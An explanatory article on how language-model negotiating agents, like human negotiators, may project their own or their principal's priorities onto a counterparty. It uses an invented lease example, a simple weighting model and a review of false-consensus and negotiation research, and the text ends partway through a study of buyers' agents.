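# False-consensus projection when language-model agents estimate an opposing party's preferences

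## What projection means when an agent bargains for someone

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set up to carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent can negotiate a company's delivery terms with a supplier, or a tenant's lease. The person or organisation that the agent represents is its principal. The opposing party, together with any agent that represents it, is the counterparty. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) lists procurement, contracting and sales among the fields where organisations increasingly use language models.

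A principal can tell its agent what it wants, but the counterparty usually won't reveal its own preferences. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) explain in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* that negotiators hold back private information, even where sharing it could benefit both sides, because the other side might exploit it. The agent therefore has to estimate the counterparty's priorities from what the counterparty says and offers, often from little evidence. The older negotiating programs that Baarslag and colleagues surveyed may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while two people may exchange as few as ten. Language-model agents are closer to people in the number of exchanges. In an experiment Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind or Message?*, pairs of agents bargaining over a job offer or a supply contract took about six turns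 on average.

An estimator can fill the gap by projection, using its own preferences, or its principal's, as the estimate of someone else's. According to a review by the psychologist De Dreu (2014), human negotiators who lack information about the other side assume that it wants the same things they do and values them in the same way. The best-known related error is the false-consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the other choice. Psychologists often call both "egocentric bias", but that term also covers errors unrelated to estimating preferences, such as claiming too much credit for joint work.

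### The terms of a negotiation, on an invented lease

In this invented example, an agent negotiates the lease of a flat for a tenant. Three issues are open: the rent ($1,800 or $2,000 a month), the move-in date (1 June or 1 July) and the length of the lease (12 or 24 months). Each side has priority weights, which measure how much each issue matters to it and sum to 100. The tenant's weights are 50 for rent, 30 for move-in date and 20 for lease length. The landlord's are 30, 10 and 60, in the same order.

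The tenant wants the low rent and the short lease, and the landlord wants the high rent and the long lease. Both want 1 June, because the tenant has to leave another flat in May and the landlord's flat is standing empty. Each side scores a deal by adding up the weights of the issues on which it gets its way. With a June start, there are four possible deals:

| Rent | Lease length | Tenant's points | Landlord's points |
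|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 12 months | 50 | 40 |
| $1,800 | 24 months | 80 | 70 |
| $1,800 | 12 months | 100 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 24 months | 30 | 100 |

A July start takes 30 points from the tenant and 10 from the landlord in every row.

Adding up points in this way is a common simplification. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) scores simulated hiring talks by the same rule, with no interaction between issues. Real preferences interact. For example, a tenant might mind a July start much less if the lease runs for two years.

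The move-in date is a compatible issue because both sides want the same outcome and only have to notice that they agree. Rent and lease length are integrative issues. The sides want opposite outcomes on each but weight the two differently, so both sides benefit from trading one issue against the other. On a distributive issue, the sides want opposite outcomes and care equally, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Rent would be distributive if the landlord also gave it 50 points.

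A party's reservation value is the lowest total value at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. It depends on the party's alternatives. If the tenant could instead rent another flat worth 40 points, the tenant's reservation value is 40. If the landlord's is 30, the landlord would reject the deal in the third row, which gives the landlord only 10.

A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. Three of the eight possible leases, shown in the last three rows of the table, are on the frontier. The lease in the first row is not, because the one in the second row gives each side 30 more points. In moving from the first lease to the second, the tenant accepts the longer lease in return for the lower rent, an exchange that negotiation researchers call logrolling.

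Language-model agents often fail to reach the frontier. In the simulated commerce of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the Claude model in the comparison reached it most often, 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 reached it 14.5% of the time. These figures measure the quality of deals but don't show why the agents missed better ones. Projection is one possible cause, and poor bargaining is another. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents given a ranked list of the counterparty's priorities did not reliably use that knowledge to their own advantage, even though they had modelled the priorities accurately.

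### Two sources, and two things to project

An agent's estimate can lean towards "its own" preferences in two senses. The first sense is the leanings a language model has from training, which it would show even without a principal. If its training text presents rent as the main thing landlords and tenants argue about, the model may assume that any landlord cares most about rent. The second sense is the payoffs its principal gave it, in this case a line in its instructions that sets rent at 50.

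Projection can come from an agent's assigned payoffs or from leanings it acquired in training, and changing the principal separates the two. If the same agent works for a new tenant who cares mostly about lease length, the assigned payoffs pull its estimate of the landlord's preferences towards lease length, while the trained leaning still pulls it towards rent. Li and colleagues used this logic when they kept the record of a negotiation fixed and changed only the point table of the model that read it. The estimates changed with the table, which is direct evidence of projection from assigned payoffs. The comparison cannot detect trained leanings, because the same trained model produced both estimates. Li and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, having an agent commit to a hypothesis about the other side before it sees its own point table. This could only reduce projection from assigned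 payoffs.

The agent can also project either how much an issue matters or which outcome is preferred. In the first case, it assumes that the landlord, like the tenant, cares most about rent. In the second, it assumes that the landlord, like the tenant, would prefer a 12-month lease. The second mistake is unlikely for rent, since everyone knows that landlords want higher rent and tenants want lower rent. It is easy to make for lease length, because some landlords do like short leases. For the move-in date, projecting the tenant's preference gives the right answer because both happen to want the same date.

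Human negotiators often err in the opposite direction on compatible issues. *They saw a negotiation*, a set of experiments with observers of a negotiation, defines the incompatibility error as the belief that the other party's interests are completely opposed to one's own when they are completely compatible. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found this error to be unrelated to the fixed-sum error, the mistaken belief that whatever one side gains the other must lose. A negotiator can be right about what matters to the other side but wrong about what it wants, or the reverse, so a test that scores only one will miss mistakes about the other. Cosentino and colleagues score both in their simulated car sales, counting a belief about the counterparty as correct only if it names a feature among the counterparty's top priorities and gets the preferred direction right.

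### A simple model of the error

For the importance of issues, a single number can express the degree of projection:

estimate = λ × own weights + (1 − λ) × what the evidence shows

The agent uses only the evidence at λ = 0 and ignores it at λ = 1, where its estimate is its principal's own weights.

Economists already use a similar formula. *Projection of Private Values in Auctions* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato, 2021) describes a bidder who perceives a rival's value for a good as α times his own value plus (1 − α) times the rival's true value. Its example is an apartment in Melbourne that bidders value at A$500,000 on average. Bruce, who dislikes city living, values it at A$300,000, and Sheila, who grew up a few blocks away, values it at A$700,000. If both were rational, each would expect an unknown rival to value it at A$500,000. With α at one half, Bruce expects A$400,000 and Sheila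 expects A$600,000.

The lease model replaces the auction model's true value with what the evidence shows, because an agent never observes the truth and misleading evidence is a different problem from projection. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also distinguish projecting tastes from projecting information, in which a player overestimates how much others know of his private information. The lease model covers only tastes.

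Now return to the tenant's agent. Suppose that the landlord's messages and offers, read correctly, point to the true weights of 30, 10 and 60. At λ = 0.7 the agent's estimate is:

- rent: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44
- move-in date: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24
- lease length: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32

The landlord's top priority is lease length, which matters twice as much to them as rent, but the estimate ranks rent first. In general, the estimated weight is 30 + 20λ for rent and 60 − 40λ for lease length. The two are equal at λ = 0.5, and rent ranks first at any higher λ.

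This is enough to lose the good deal. Suppose the current draft is the first row, $2,000 for 12 months, and the agent considers offering a 24-month lease in return for a rent of $1,800. The tenant would gain 50 points on rent and lose 20 on length. The landlord would actually lose 30 on rent and gain 60 on length. But the agent estimates that the landlord would lose 44 and gain 32, ending up 12 points worse off. If the agent makes only offers it expects the other side to accept, it will never propose this one.

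| λ | Estimated weights (rent, move-in date, lease length) | Landlord's estimated gain from the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 10, 60 | +30 |
| 0.25 | 35, 15, 50 | +15 |
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 44, 24, 32 | −12 |
| 1 | 50, 30, 20 | −30 |

In the last row, the landlord's estimated loss equals the tenant's gain. An agent that fully projects its principal's weights onto the other side, and correctly assumes that the two sides want opposite things on rent and length, will find no trade between those two issues that helps both sides.

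The result is less severe if rent can take any value between $1,800 and $2,000, with points in proportion. The agent at λ = 0.7 could then still offer the long lease in exchange for a smaller rent cut. It estimates that the landlord would break even at a cut of about $145 a month, so that is the largest cut it could propose. At that rent, the tenant gains about 16 points out of an available 30. Only the tenant, the agent's own principal, loses from the projection. The deal is still on the Pareto frontier, so a researcher who checked only for efficiency would miss this loss.

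If the landlord's side proposed the trade, the tenant's agent could accept it by comparing the tenant's own points, 80 against 50, without estimating the landlord's preferences. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find the same pattern in auctions. Projection leads people to bid too much in a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid and the best bid depends on what rivals will do. It has no effect in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is best whatever rivals do. In the lease case, though, the landlord's agent won't propose the trade either if it projects to the same degree. At λ = 0.7, it estimates the tenant's weights as 36, 16 and 48 and concludes that the tenant would lose 12 points by the trade.

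Projection does not always make deals worse. Gagnon-Bartsch's *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade* analyses a buyer and a seller who each name a price for one good. When each side's value is private and independent of the other's, projection leads the seller to ask for less and the buyer to bid more than would be rational, which makes an efficient sale more likely. When the good also has an uncertain value common to both, projection makes an efficient sale less likely. The lease is a different kind of problem because its gains come from differences between the parties' priorities, which projection hides.

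Another crude assumption in the model is that the agent knows which outcome the landlord wants on each issue. If the agent projects this too, each weight needs a sign. For lease length, plus means longer and minus means shorter, so the tenant's weight is −20 and the landlord's is +60. At λ = 0.7 the mixture is +4, and the agent would conclude that the landlord hardly cares about length. Above λ = 0.75 the mixture is negative, and the agent would offer a 12-month lease as a favour to a landlord who wants 24 months. The model also uses one λ throughout, whereas the weight on one's own preferences probably varies with the evidence. Li and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the agent relies on its own preferences where the evidence does not settle the answer. Some reliance on them may even be reasonable when the agent has no other information.

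A single estimate is also not enough to determine λ. An agent that reports 44, 24 and 32 may have projected, or it may have misread the landlord's messages and happened to produce an estimate that resembles the tenant's priorities. The formula suggests a way to tell these apart, which is to change the tenant's weights and leave the evidence alone. The second term then stays fixed, so the estimate should move by λ times the change. If the tenant's weight on rent goes from 50 to 20 and the estimate of the landlord's weight on rent falls from 44 to 23, λ is 0.7. If the estimate stays at 44, the agent has made some other mistake.

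## The 1977 false-consensus experiments and when projection is an error

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, named the effect and demonstrated it in four studies of Stanford undergraduates. They claimed that people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who choose otherwise. For example, a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would do the same, but he should find it less odd than other people do. The studies measure projection by comparing people's estimates with their own choices. However, the students estimated what a large group of peers would do, which is an easier case for projection than guessing one opponent's priorities.

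### Four stories and a sandwich board

In the first study, 320 students each read one of four stories. In one, a man films a shopper praising a supermarket and asks the shopper to sign a release so the film can run as a television commercial. In another, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in groups of three that share a grade. In the third, a driver who was speeding gets a ticket with other details wrong, and can either pay a $20 fine by mail or contest the charge in court. The fourth describes a referendum on public spending for space exploration.

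Each student first estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each of the two options, then said what they would do themselves. Ross and colleagues compared the estimates of the students who chose an option with those of the students who rejected it.

| Option | Students who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who rejected it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
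| Sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write individual papers | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote for a cutback in space spending | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |

The average gap was 17.2 points, and the difference was statistically significant in every story.

People can show the false-consensus effect without believing that they are in the majority. The students who refused to sign the release estimated that 57.3% of their peers would sign. People can also show the effect while underestimating support for their own choice. Of the students who read the term-paper story, 80% preferred individual papers, but they estimated that only 67.4% of their peers did. The 20% who preferred group papers made a much larger error, estimating that 54.1% shared their preference.

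In a questionnaire study, 80 students described themselves on a long list of traits, habits and opinions and estimated how many college students would give each answer. On 32 of 34 items, students who gave an answer thought it more common than other students did, but the size of this gap varied a lot. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63.3% of students shared this view, while those who did not expect it put the figure at 34.6%. The gap averaged only about 6 points on the five items about personal preferences, which come closest to what a negotiator has to estimate. Students who preferred brown bread to white thought this preference more common than white-bread eaters did, by 15 points. For the choice between basketball and football, the gap was tiny and in the opposite direction.

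The best-known study tested whether the effect would appear when people made a real decision. An experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and to record people's remarks. They could refuse and still get their course credit. The board read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Across both signs, the 48 students who agreed estimated that 62.2% of their peers would agree, while the 32 who refused estimated 33.0%. "Repent" produced the widest gap, 63.5% against 23.3%. Exactly half of the students asked to wear that sign agreed. Among another 104 students who only read about the request, the corresponding estimates were 61.4% and 30.4%.

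Later researchers have replicated the basic finding many times. A 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues covered 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect overall (described in Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, *False Consensus Effect*).

### The explanations that Ross and colleagues offered

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes, which can operate together. People mostly know others who resemble them, so the behaviour they see is a biased sample. Their own choice also comes to mind more easily than the alternative, and people tend to think that what they can easily imagine is more likely. They may also want to believe that others would do the same, because this makes their choice feel like a sensible response to the situation.

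Another explanation is that the supermarket story is ambiguous, so a student who reads it has to imagine the interviewer and the setting. If the student pictures a friendly man and a harmless commercial, signing seems natural for the student and for everyone else. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this account by reporting larger effects on items that leave more room for interpretation.

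If ambiguity is the cause, the student's judgements "I would sign" and "others would sign" both come from the same interpretation of the situation, and the student did not infer the second from the first. The 1977 studies cannot rule this out because the students chose their own options. An experimenter who assigns preferences, as Li and colleagues did when they changed a model's point table, can test whether the preferences themselves change the estimate.

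### Dawes's objection: one's own choice is evidence

In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that two groups may both be reasoning correctly when they give different estimates for the same population, even though at least one estimate must be wrong. Krueger and Clement (1994) set out his argument and its arithmetic in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*.

Each student knows his or her own choice, which the others don't know. That choice is a sample of one from the student population. If a student knows nothing else, even a sample of one should change the estimate considerably.

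Suppose an urn holds 100 chips, each red or blue, and every mixture from no blue chips to 100 is equally likely. Before any draw, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%. Then someone draws a chip at random and it is blue. This rules out the all-red urn and makes mostly blue urns more likely. By Bayes's rule, the new probability of each mixture is its old probability times its share of blue chips, divided by 0.5, the overall chance of drawing blue. The probability of the urn with 80 blue chips, for example, rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158. Averaging the share of blue over all the mixtures, weighted by their new probabilities, gives a new estimate of about 67%.

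For a large population there is a shortcut. After n observations, of which k are blue, the estimated share of blue is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The same calculation applies when the observation is a student's own choice instead of a chip. A student who chose to sign the release has seen one signature in one observation, so k = 1, n = 1 and the estimated share of signers is 2/3. A student who refused has k = 0 and should estimate 1/3. Two rational students who chose differently would therefore differ by 33 points in their estimates.

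That is almost twice the average gap in the four stories and larger than the combined gaps for the sandwich board, which were 29 points for the real request and 31 for the imagined one. By this standard, most of the students projected too little, if anything. The real "Repent" request is the clear exception, with a gap of 40 points.

The calculation assumes that the students knew nothing about their peers, which can't be quite right. If two people share all their other observations and differ only in their own choice, the formula justifies a gap of 1/(n + 2) between their estimates, where n is the number of observations, including their own choice. The gap should shrink as they learn more. A gap of 17 points is about right for someone who knows how three other students would choose. Stanford undergraduates surely knew more than that about each other, though perhaps not about whether their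 friends would agree to appear in a commercial.

A different starting belief can also justify a larger gap. If a student believed that nearly all students would react to the "Repent" sign in the same way, but didn't know which way, the student's own reaction would be very informative, and a gap of 40 points could be reasonable. So we can't tell from the size of the gap whether the students made a mistake unless we know what else they believed.

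### Does the effect survive information about other people?

Krueger and Clement used the term "truly false" consensus effect for the part of the effect that good statistical reasoning cannot explain. They looked for it by giving people information that should have made them rely less on their own choices.

In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many of the Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign. They revised their estimates after imagining that they had met one participant who had agreed, and again after hearing about samples of 3 and 20 who had all agreed. At first, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than the others did. After the sample of 20, the gap was still 14.9 points. Krueger and Clement calculated that a gap of about 4.5 points would have been justified.

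Both groups also gave too little weight to the sample. After hearing of 20 people who had all agreed, they estimated that 66.7% and 51.8% of students had agreed, when the formula gives about 95%. Another 97 students did the same exercise with chips from an urn and reached an estimate of 83.6%. After the first blue chip, three-quarters of them left their estimate at 50%. This counts against the idea that people project because they understand Dawes's argument, since they would then presumably treat one chip as evidence too.

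In a second experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and saw one answer that supposedly came from a randomly chosen earlier participant. When the two answers differed, they should have roughly cancelled out. But students who agreed while the other person disagreed estimated that 58.9% of people would agree, and those in the reverse position estimated 47.2%. Overall, a student's own answer shifted the estimate by about 21 points and the other person's by less than 10.

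Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, found the opposite. They paid people for accurate estimates and, in half the rounds, showed them the real choices of four others in the session. In those rounds, people gave their own choice less weight than they should have.

This left open whether the money or the information had removed the effect. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, tested this in an experiment with 128 students. Each student started with 10 euros and belonged to a group of four. Any member could call a lottery, which took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave 10 euros to one of the four at random. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had called a lottery, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right.

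In one version of the experiment, the computer showed students how many members of their own group had called a lottery. In another, it showed them only their own earnings, from which they could work out the number. A student with 16 euros, for example, could infer that the group had held two lotteries and that he had won one of them. Either way, all four members of a group could know this number, so their own choices should have made no difference to their estimates.

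When the students had to work out the number, the false-consensus effect was clear. In all ten groups where members had made different choices, those who called a lottery gave higher estimates than those who did not. When the computer showed the number, the pattern reversed in seven of nine such groups, with one tie. The students who had to work out the number also spent less time on their estimates, 59 seconds compared with 77, which suggests that most of them did not try to work it out.

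Paying for accuracy did not remove the effect on its own. In a third version, students could earn 5 euros for correctly estimating their own group's choices before receiving any information. Those who had called a lottery still gave higher estimates. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Brett Pelham describes similar evidence from a television game show. Contestants who knew the answer to a trivia question overestimated how many audience members knew it, even though accurate estimates could win them large prizes.

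It is unclear why explicit information worked for Engelmann and Strobel but not for Krueger and Clement. One possible reason is that the lottery players learned about real decisions that had just affected their own earnings, while Krueger and Clement asked students to suppose they had met people from an old study at another university. The version with hidden information is closer to negotiation, where an agent usually has to infer the counterparty's priorities too.

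Reducing projection did not make the estimates more accurate in this experiment. Students who received the number directly missed the true figure by 3.08 people on average, and those who had to infer it missed by 2.71. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that the better-informed students relied too heavily on the choices of only a few people.

### When projecting more would help

People who project their own views onto others can estimate opinion better than people who do not, because a person is more likely to hold the majority view than the minority view on any given question. Krueger and Clement credit Hoch (1987) with this point.

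Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and then what percentage of adults would agree. The students' estimates correlated only 0.07 with the true percentages. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01, so what little accuracy the students had came from projection.

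They nevertheless projected too much on average. They tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they endorsed, compared with those they rejected. Neither warning them about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after each estimate reduced this tendency.

The students also failed to adjust how much they projected to how typical they were. Those whose answers closely matched public opinion had good reason to project more than the others, but the correlation between a student's typicality and the amount of projection was almost exactly zero.

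### How much weight one's own preferences deserve

We can turn this into a rule for negotiation. Take the lease from the previous section, where the tenant's priority weight on rent is 50. Suppose that tenants on average give rent a weight of 40 and landlords give it 35, and that the weights vary equally widely within each group. Let r be the correlation between the two sides' weights over many leases. With no other evidence about this landlord, the best straight-line estimate is:

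landlords' average + r × (tenant's weight − tenants' average)

At r = 0.5 this gives 35 + 0.5 × 10 = 40. At r = 0 the tenant's preferences don't help predict the landlord's, so the estimate is the landlords' average of 35. At r = −0.5 the estimate is 30, because a tenant who cares more than average about rent tends to face a landlord who cares less than average.

Dawes's calculation is a special case of this formula. Count signing the release as 1 and refusing as 0. If every share of signers is equally likely, the average is 1/2 and the correlation between two students' choices is 1/3. For a student who signed, the formula gives 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

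Evidence about the particular landlord reduces the weight that the tenant's own preferences deserve. If w is the weight on that evidence, the estimate becomes:

w × evidence + (1 − w) × estimate without evidence

The justified weight on one's own preferences is then r × (1 − w). The value of w depends on how uncertain the estimate was beforehand and how reliable the evidence is. Suppose priority weights have a standard deviation of 10 points on both sides, and the landlord's messages suggest a weight of 30 with a typical error of 5. Before the messages, the variance of the estimate is 100 × (1 − r²). Dividing this variance by the sum of it and the error variance, 25, gives w.

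| Correlation r | Estimate without evidence | Justified weight on own preferences | Estimate with evidence | Justified weight on own preferences, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 30 | −0.5 | 30 | −0.125 |

The pattern matters more than the invented numbers. An agent with decent evidence should project little, even when the correlation is positive and fairly strong. With no correlation, it has no reason to project even when evidence is scarce, and should fall back on what landlords usually want. The simple model in the previous section lacked this option because it mixed only the agent's own weights and the evidence.

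The Stanford students were estimating the choices of people much like themselves, so they had reason to expect a positive correlation with their own choices. A negotiator often has no such reason. Some shared circumstances, such as a housing shortage that makes rent more important to everyone, might push both sides' priorities in the same direction. But a tenant's urgent need to move in June is little evidence of the landlord's plans. The correlation can also be negative, for instance when companies choose partners whose needs complement their own, or when an experimenter gives the two sides reversed priorities so that they have something to trade.

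People may already take some account of this. Krueger and Clement report that in an earlier study by Krueger and Zeiger, people showed the truly false consensus effect when they judged the general population or their own gender, but not when they judged the other gender. A negotiating opponent is not the same as a member of another social group, though, so this is only a hint that people would project less onto an opponent.

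### Measuring projection by regression

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) applied the same kind of measurement to people's predictions about an AI system. Participants made a series of economic choices, for example between safe and risky rewards or between earlier and later payments. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the model's average choice.

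Participants tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. He and colleagues describe this with a parameter ρ, the weight a person puts on their own choice when predicting the AI's. The remaining weight goes to the average human choice. The model also allows people to anticipate some of the AI's actual departure from that average, but the amount they anticipate is the same for everyone facing the same problem. Regressing people's predictions on their own choices in one problem therefore gives a slope of ρ. If ρ is 0.4, two people whose choices differ by $10 will make predictions that differ by $4.

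In their model, correct beliefs have a ρ of zero because the AI's choice does not depend on who is predicting it. Dawes's objection applies here too, since a participant who doesn't know what people usually choose can learn something from their own choice, and might reasonably expect the AI to resemble people. The slope measures how much someone projects, but it must be compared with the justified weight to show how much of that projection is a mistake.

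He and colleagues also ran the experiment with people predicting other people's choices. People projected about as strongly as the AI had, but their predictions were substantially more accurate.

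## How human negotiators misjudge the other side's priorities

Negotiators usually have less reason to project than the Stanford students did, yet in experiments they often misjudge each other. Most of these experiments measure only how accurate negotiators' beliefs are, but a few also test whether the errors follow the negotiators' own preferences.

### The fixed-sum expectation

Thompson and Hastie ran two studies to test whether misperceptions explain why people settle for poor compromises when better deals are available. One such misperception is the fixed-sum expectation, the belief that one side's gain is the other's loss. Before negotiating, most participants expected the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own.

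*Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) describes three ways of detecting this belief: numerical estimates, rating scales, and comments that negotiators made while thinking aloud. Numerical estimates are the easiest to check, because a researcher can measure a negotiator's error by comparing them with the other side's true weights, though this doesn't explain what caused the error.

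Many negotiators gave up the belief once they started talking and discovered that both sides could gain. Most of this learning took place within the first few minutes. Negotiators who understood the other side's interests more accurately did better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Errors in the first five minutes predicted how well people did, unlike the beliefs they brought to the table.

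A bad first guess may do little harm if the conversation corrects it quickly. However, the link between early learning and high earnings is only a correlation. A negotiator who spots a trade early has more time to work it out, but a talkative opponent could also cause both the early learning and the high earnings.

In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) describes asking executives why they had missed beneficial trades in a simulated negotiation. They said they hadn't known such trades were possible. He thinks people apply win-lose thinking too broadly. It fits a sports match or haggling over a single price, but most business negotiations involve several issues.

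The same thinking can distort the evidence a negotiator receives. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross, who had led the false-consensus experiments, and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms-reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union and 16% thought it favoured the United States. When the interviewer implied that President Reagan had proposed it, both figures were 27%. An offer to give something up is a clue that the other side cares less about it than about something else, but a negotiator who thinks "if they are offering it, it can't be worth much" will misread that clue.

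### Missing an issue on which both sides agree

Negotiators also overlook compatible issues, where both sides want the same outcome. Thompson and Hastie found that a substantial number of people failed to notice such issues and settled for something worse. Bazerman reports that in a simulation by Thompson with eight issues, two of them compatible, 39% of pairs missed the outcome they both preferred on at least one of the compatible issues.

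His example is staff training. A company wants better-trained staff because they can do more kinds of work, and the staff want training because it makes their jobs more secure. An employee who assumes that management will resist anything employees want may ask for less training than both sides would like. Even in the pairs that reached the shared outcome, negotiators often believed they had beaten the other side on that issue, which could make them overconfident in their bargaining.

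On a compatible issue, both sides want the same outcome, so a negotiator who assumes the other side shares their preference is right, as with the move-in date in the lease. Failing to notice a compatible issue therefore can't come from projecting one's preferred outcome onto the other side.

### How projection could produce the fixed-sum expectation

In *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, Bottom and Paese (1997) argue that the fixed-sum expectation comes from the same process as false consensus. Negotiators use their own preferences to guess the other side's, so they expect that each side can gain only at the other's expense.

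Projection can explain why negotiators expect conflict only if they assume that each issue matters as much to the other side as it does to them, but that the two sides want opposite outcomes. If they also projected the outcomes they want, they should expect agreement. The assumption of opposite outcomes often comes from the parties' roles, as it does when a landlord and a tenant negotiate rent.

In the lease, full projection hid the trade between rent and lease length. A little algebra shows that it hides every other trade too. Let wᵢ be the tenant's weight on issue i and vᵢ the landlord's. Let xᵢ be how far a proposed change moves that issue towards the tenant's preferred outcome, with a negative number for a move towards the landlord's. If the two sides want opposite outcomes on every issue, then:

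tenant's gain = sum of wᵢxᵢ

landlord's gain = −(sum of vᵢxᵢ)

A tenant who assumes that vᵢ = wᵢ on every issue will calculate the landlord's gain from any package as equal to the tenant's own loss. Trades that help both sides exist only where the ratios between the weights differ, so the tenant will see none.

Conversely, someone who assumes "your gain is my loss" must conclude that vᵢ = wᵢ. A negotiator who projects and one who simply expects conflict will therefore report the same weights for the other side. Changing the negotiator's own payoffs would not separate them either, because both estimates would move with the payoffs. Such a test can show that an estimate depends on the estimator's own preferences, but not whether the estimator assumed similarity or conflict.

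As the first section mentioned, the fixed-sum error and the failure to notice compatible issues were unrelated, which is some evidence for the projection account. If a general belief in conflict caused the fixed-sum error, it should also make people miss compatible issues, so the same people should tend to make both errors.

Bottom and Paese tested their account by giving some negotiators stereotypic cues, which suggested what a typical person on the other side would want. If people use their own preferences because they lack better information, a cue should change what they expect. The negotiators who received cues did anticipate that both sides could gain, and they reached highly efficient agreements very quickly. This fits the projection account but doesn't prove it, because a clear hint about the other side's priorities might also change the mind of someone who had expected conflict.

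More direct evidence of false consensus among negotiators exists, but it concerns their ethics, not their priorities. In *From belief to deceit*, Mason, Wiley and Ames asked people which of three views of negotiation was closest to their own: a game in which deception is normal, a matter of weighing costs and benefits, or a matter of principle. Participants also estimated how many others would choose each view. In a sample of 125 American adults, those who saw negotiation as a game thought 47% of people agreed with them. The estimate was 27% among those who favored weighing costs and benefits and 25% among those who chose principle. As Dawes argued, some difference between the groups is reasonable.

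Only 7% of the sample saw negotiation as a game. Even the most principled group overestimated this share by more than a factor of three, and projection can't explain that, since these people did not hold the view themselves. Mason and colleagues attribute it to pessimism about other people. An estimate of an opponent can thus contain errors from both projection and pessimism, and a researcher who looks only at its accuracy can't separate them.

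### What a wrong guess costs

Bottom and Paese also paired some negotiators with a counterparty whose preferences did not fit the stereotype. Although the cue was misleading, these negotiators reached agreements that were no less efficient than those of negotiators who had received no cue.

The lease example suggests one explanation. Suppose the tenant has heard that landlords care most about long leases, but this landlord's weights are 60 for rent, 30 for lease length and 10 for the move-in date. The current draft sets the rent at $2,000 on a 12-month lease starting in June. The tenant offers to stay for 24 months if the rent drops to $1,800. This landlord would lose 60 points and gain 30, so the landlord refuses. The draft still stands, the tenant has only used up one message, and the refusal suggests that this landlord cares about rent.

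Now suppose the tenant wrongly believes that no trade is possible. The tenant makes no offer, so nothing corrects the belief, and it can last the whole negotiation. By contrast, a negotiator who wrongly believes that a trade is possible will propose it, and the other side's answer will test the belief.

Larsen offers a related explanation in *A Cure for Fixed-Sum Reasoning*, a summary of the experiment for business readers: a stereotype gives the negotiator a reason to wonder whether this particular opponent fits it, and so to ask.

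Wrong estimates can still be harmful. Negotiators without a cue are a low standard for comparison if most of them start out expecting a fixed sum. Efficiency also doesn't measure how a deal divides value between the parties, so a misled negotiator could reach an efficient deal and still concede far more than necessary, as the tenant's agent did in the first section when rent could take any value. The explanation from the lease also depends on having time for another offer.

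### People who act or decide for someone else

In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) studied how well people estimate an owner's reservation value, the lowest price the owner will accept. They used the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. The experiment allowed only one offer, which made the harm from a wrong estimate easy to see.

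In the first experiment, 31 of 61 Cornell students received university coffee mugs. On average, the owners wanted at least $5.40 to sell, while the students without mugs would pay at most $1.56. Each side thought the other's price was closer to its own than it was. Owners estimated that buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers estimated that owners would accept $4.06. Among students in the same role, those who valued the mug more also thought the other side valued it more, with a correlation of 0.42, which is evidence of projection as well as inaccuracy. Students who had learned about the endowment effect in class made errors just as large, and in a second experiment a $2 reward for accuracy made no significant difference.

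Van Boven and colleagues then had 26 students act as buyers' agents. Each agent had $10 from a hypothetical buyer and could make one offer for an owner's mug. If the offer was at least as high as the owner's lowest price, the agent kept the rest of the $10; otherwise, the agent got nothing. The offers averaged $4.92, the owners' lowest prices averaged $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded.

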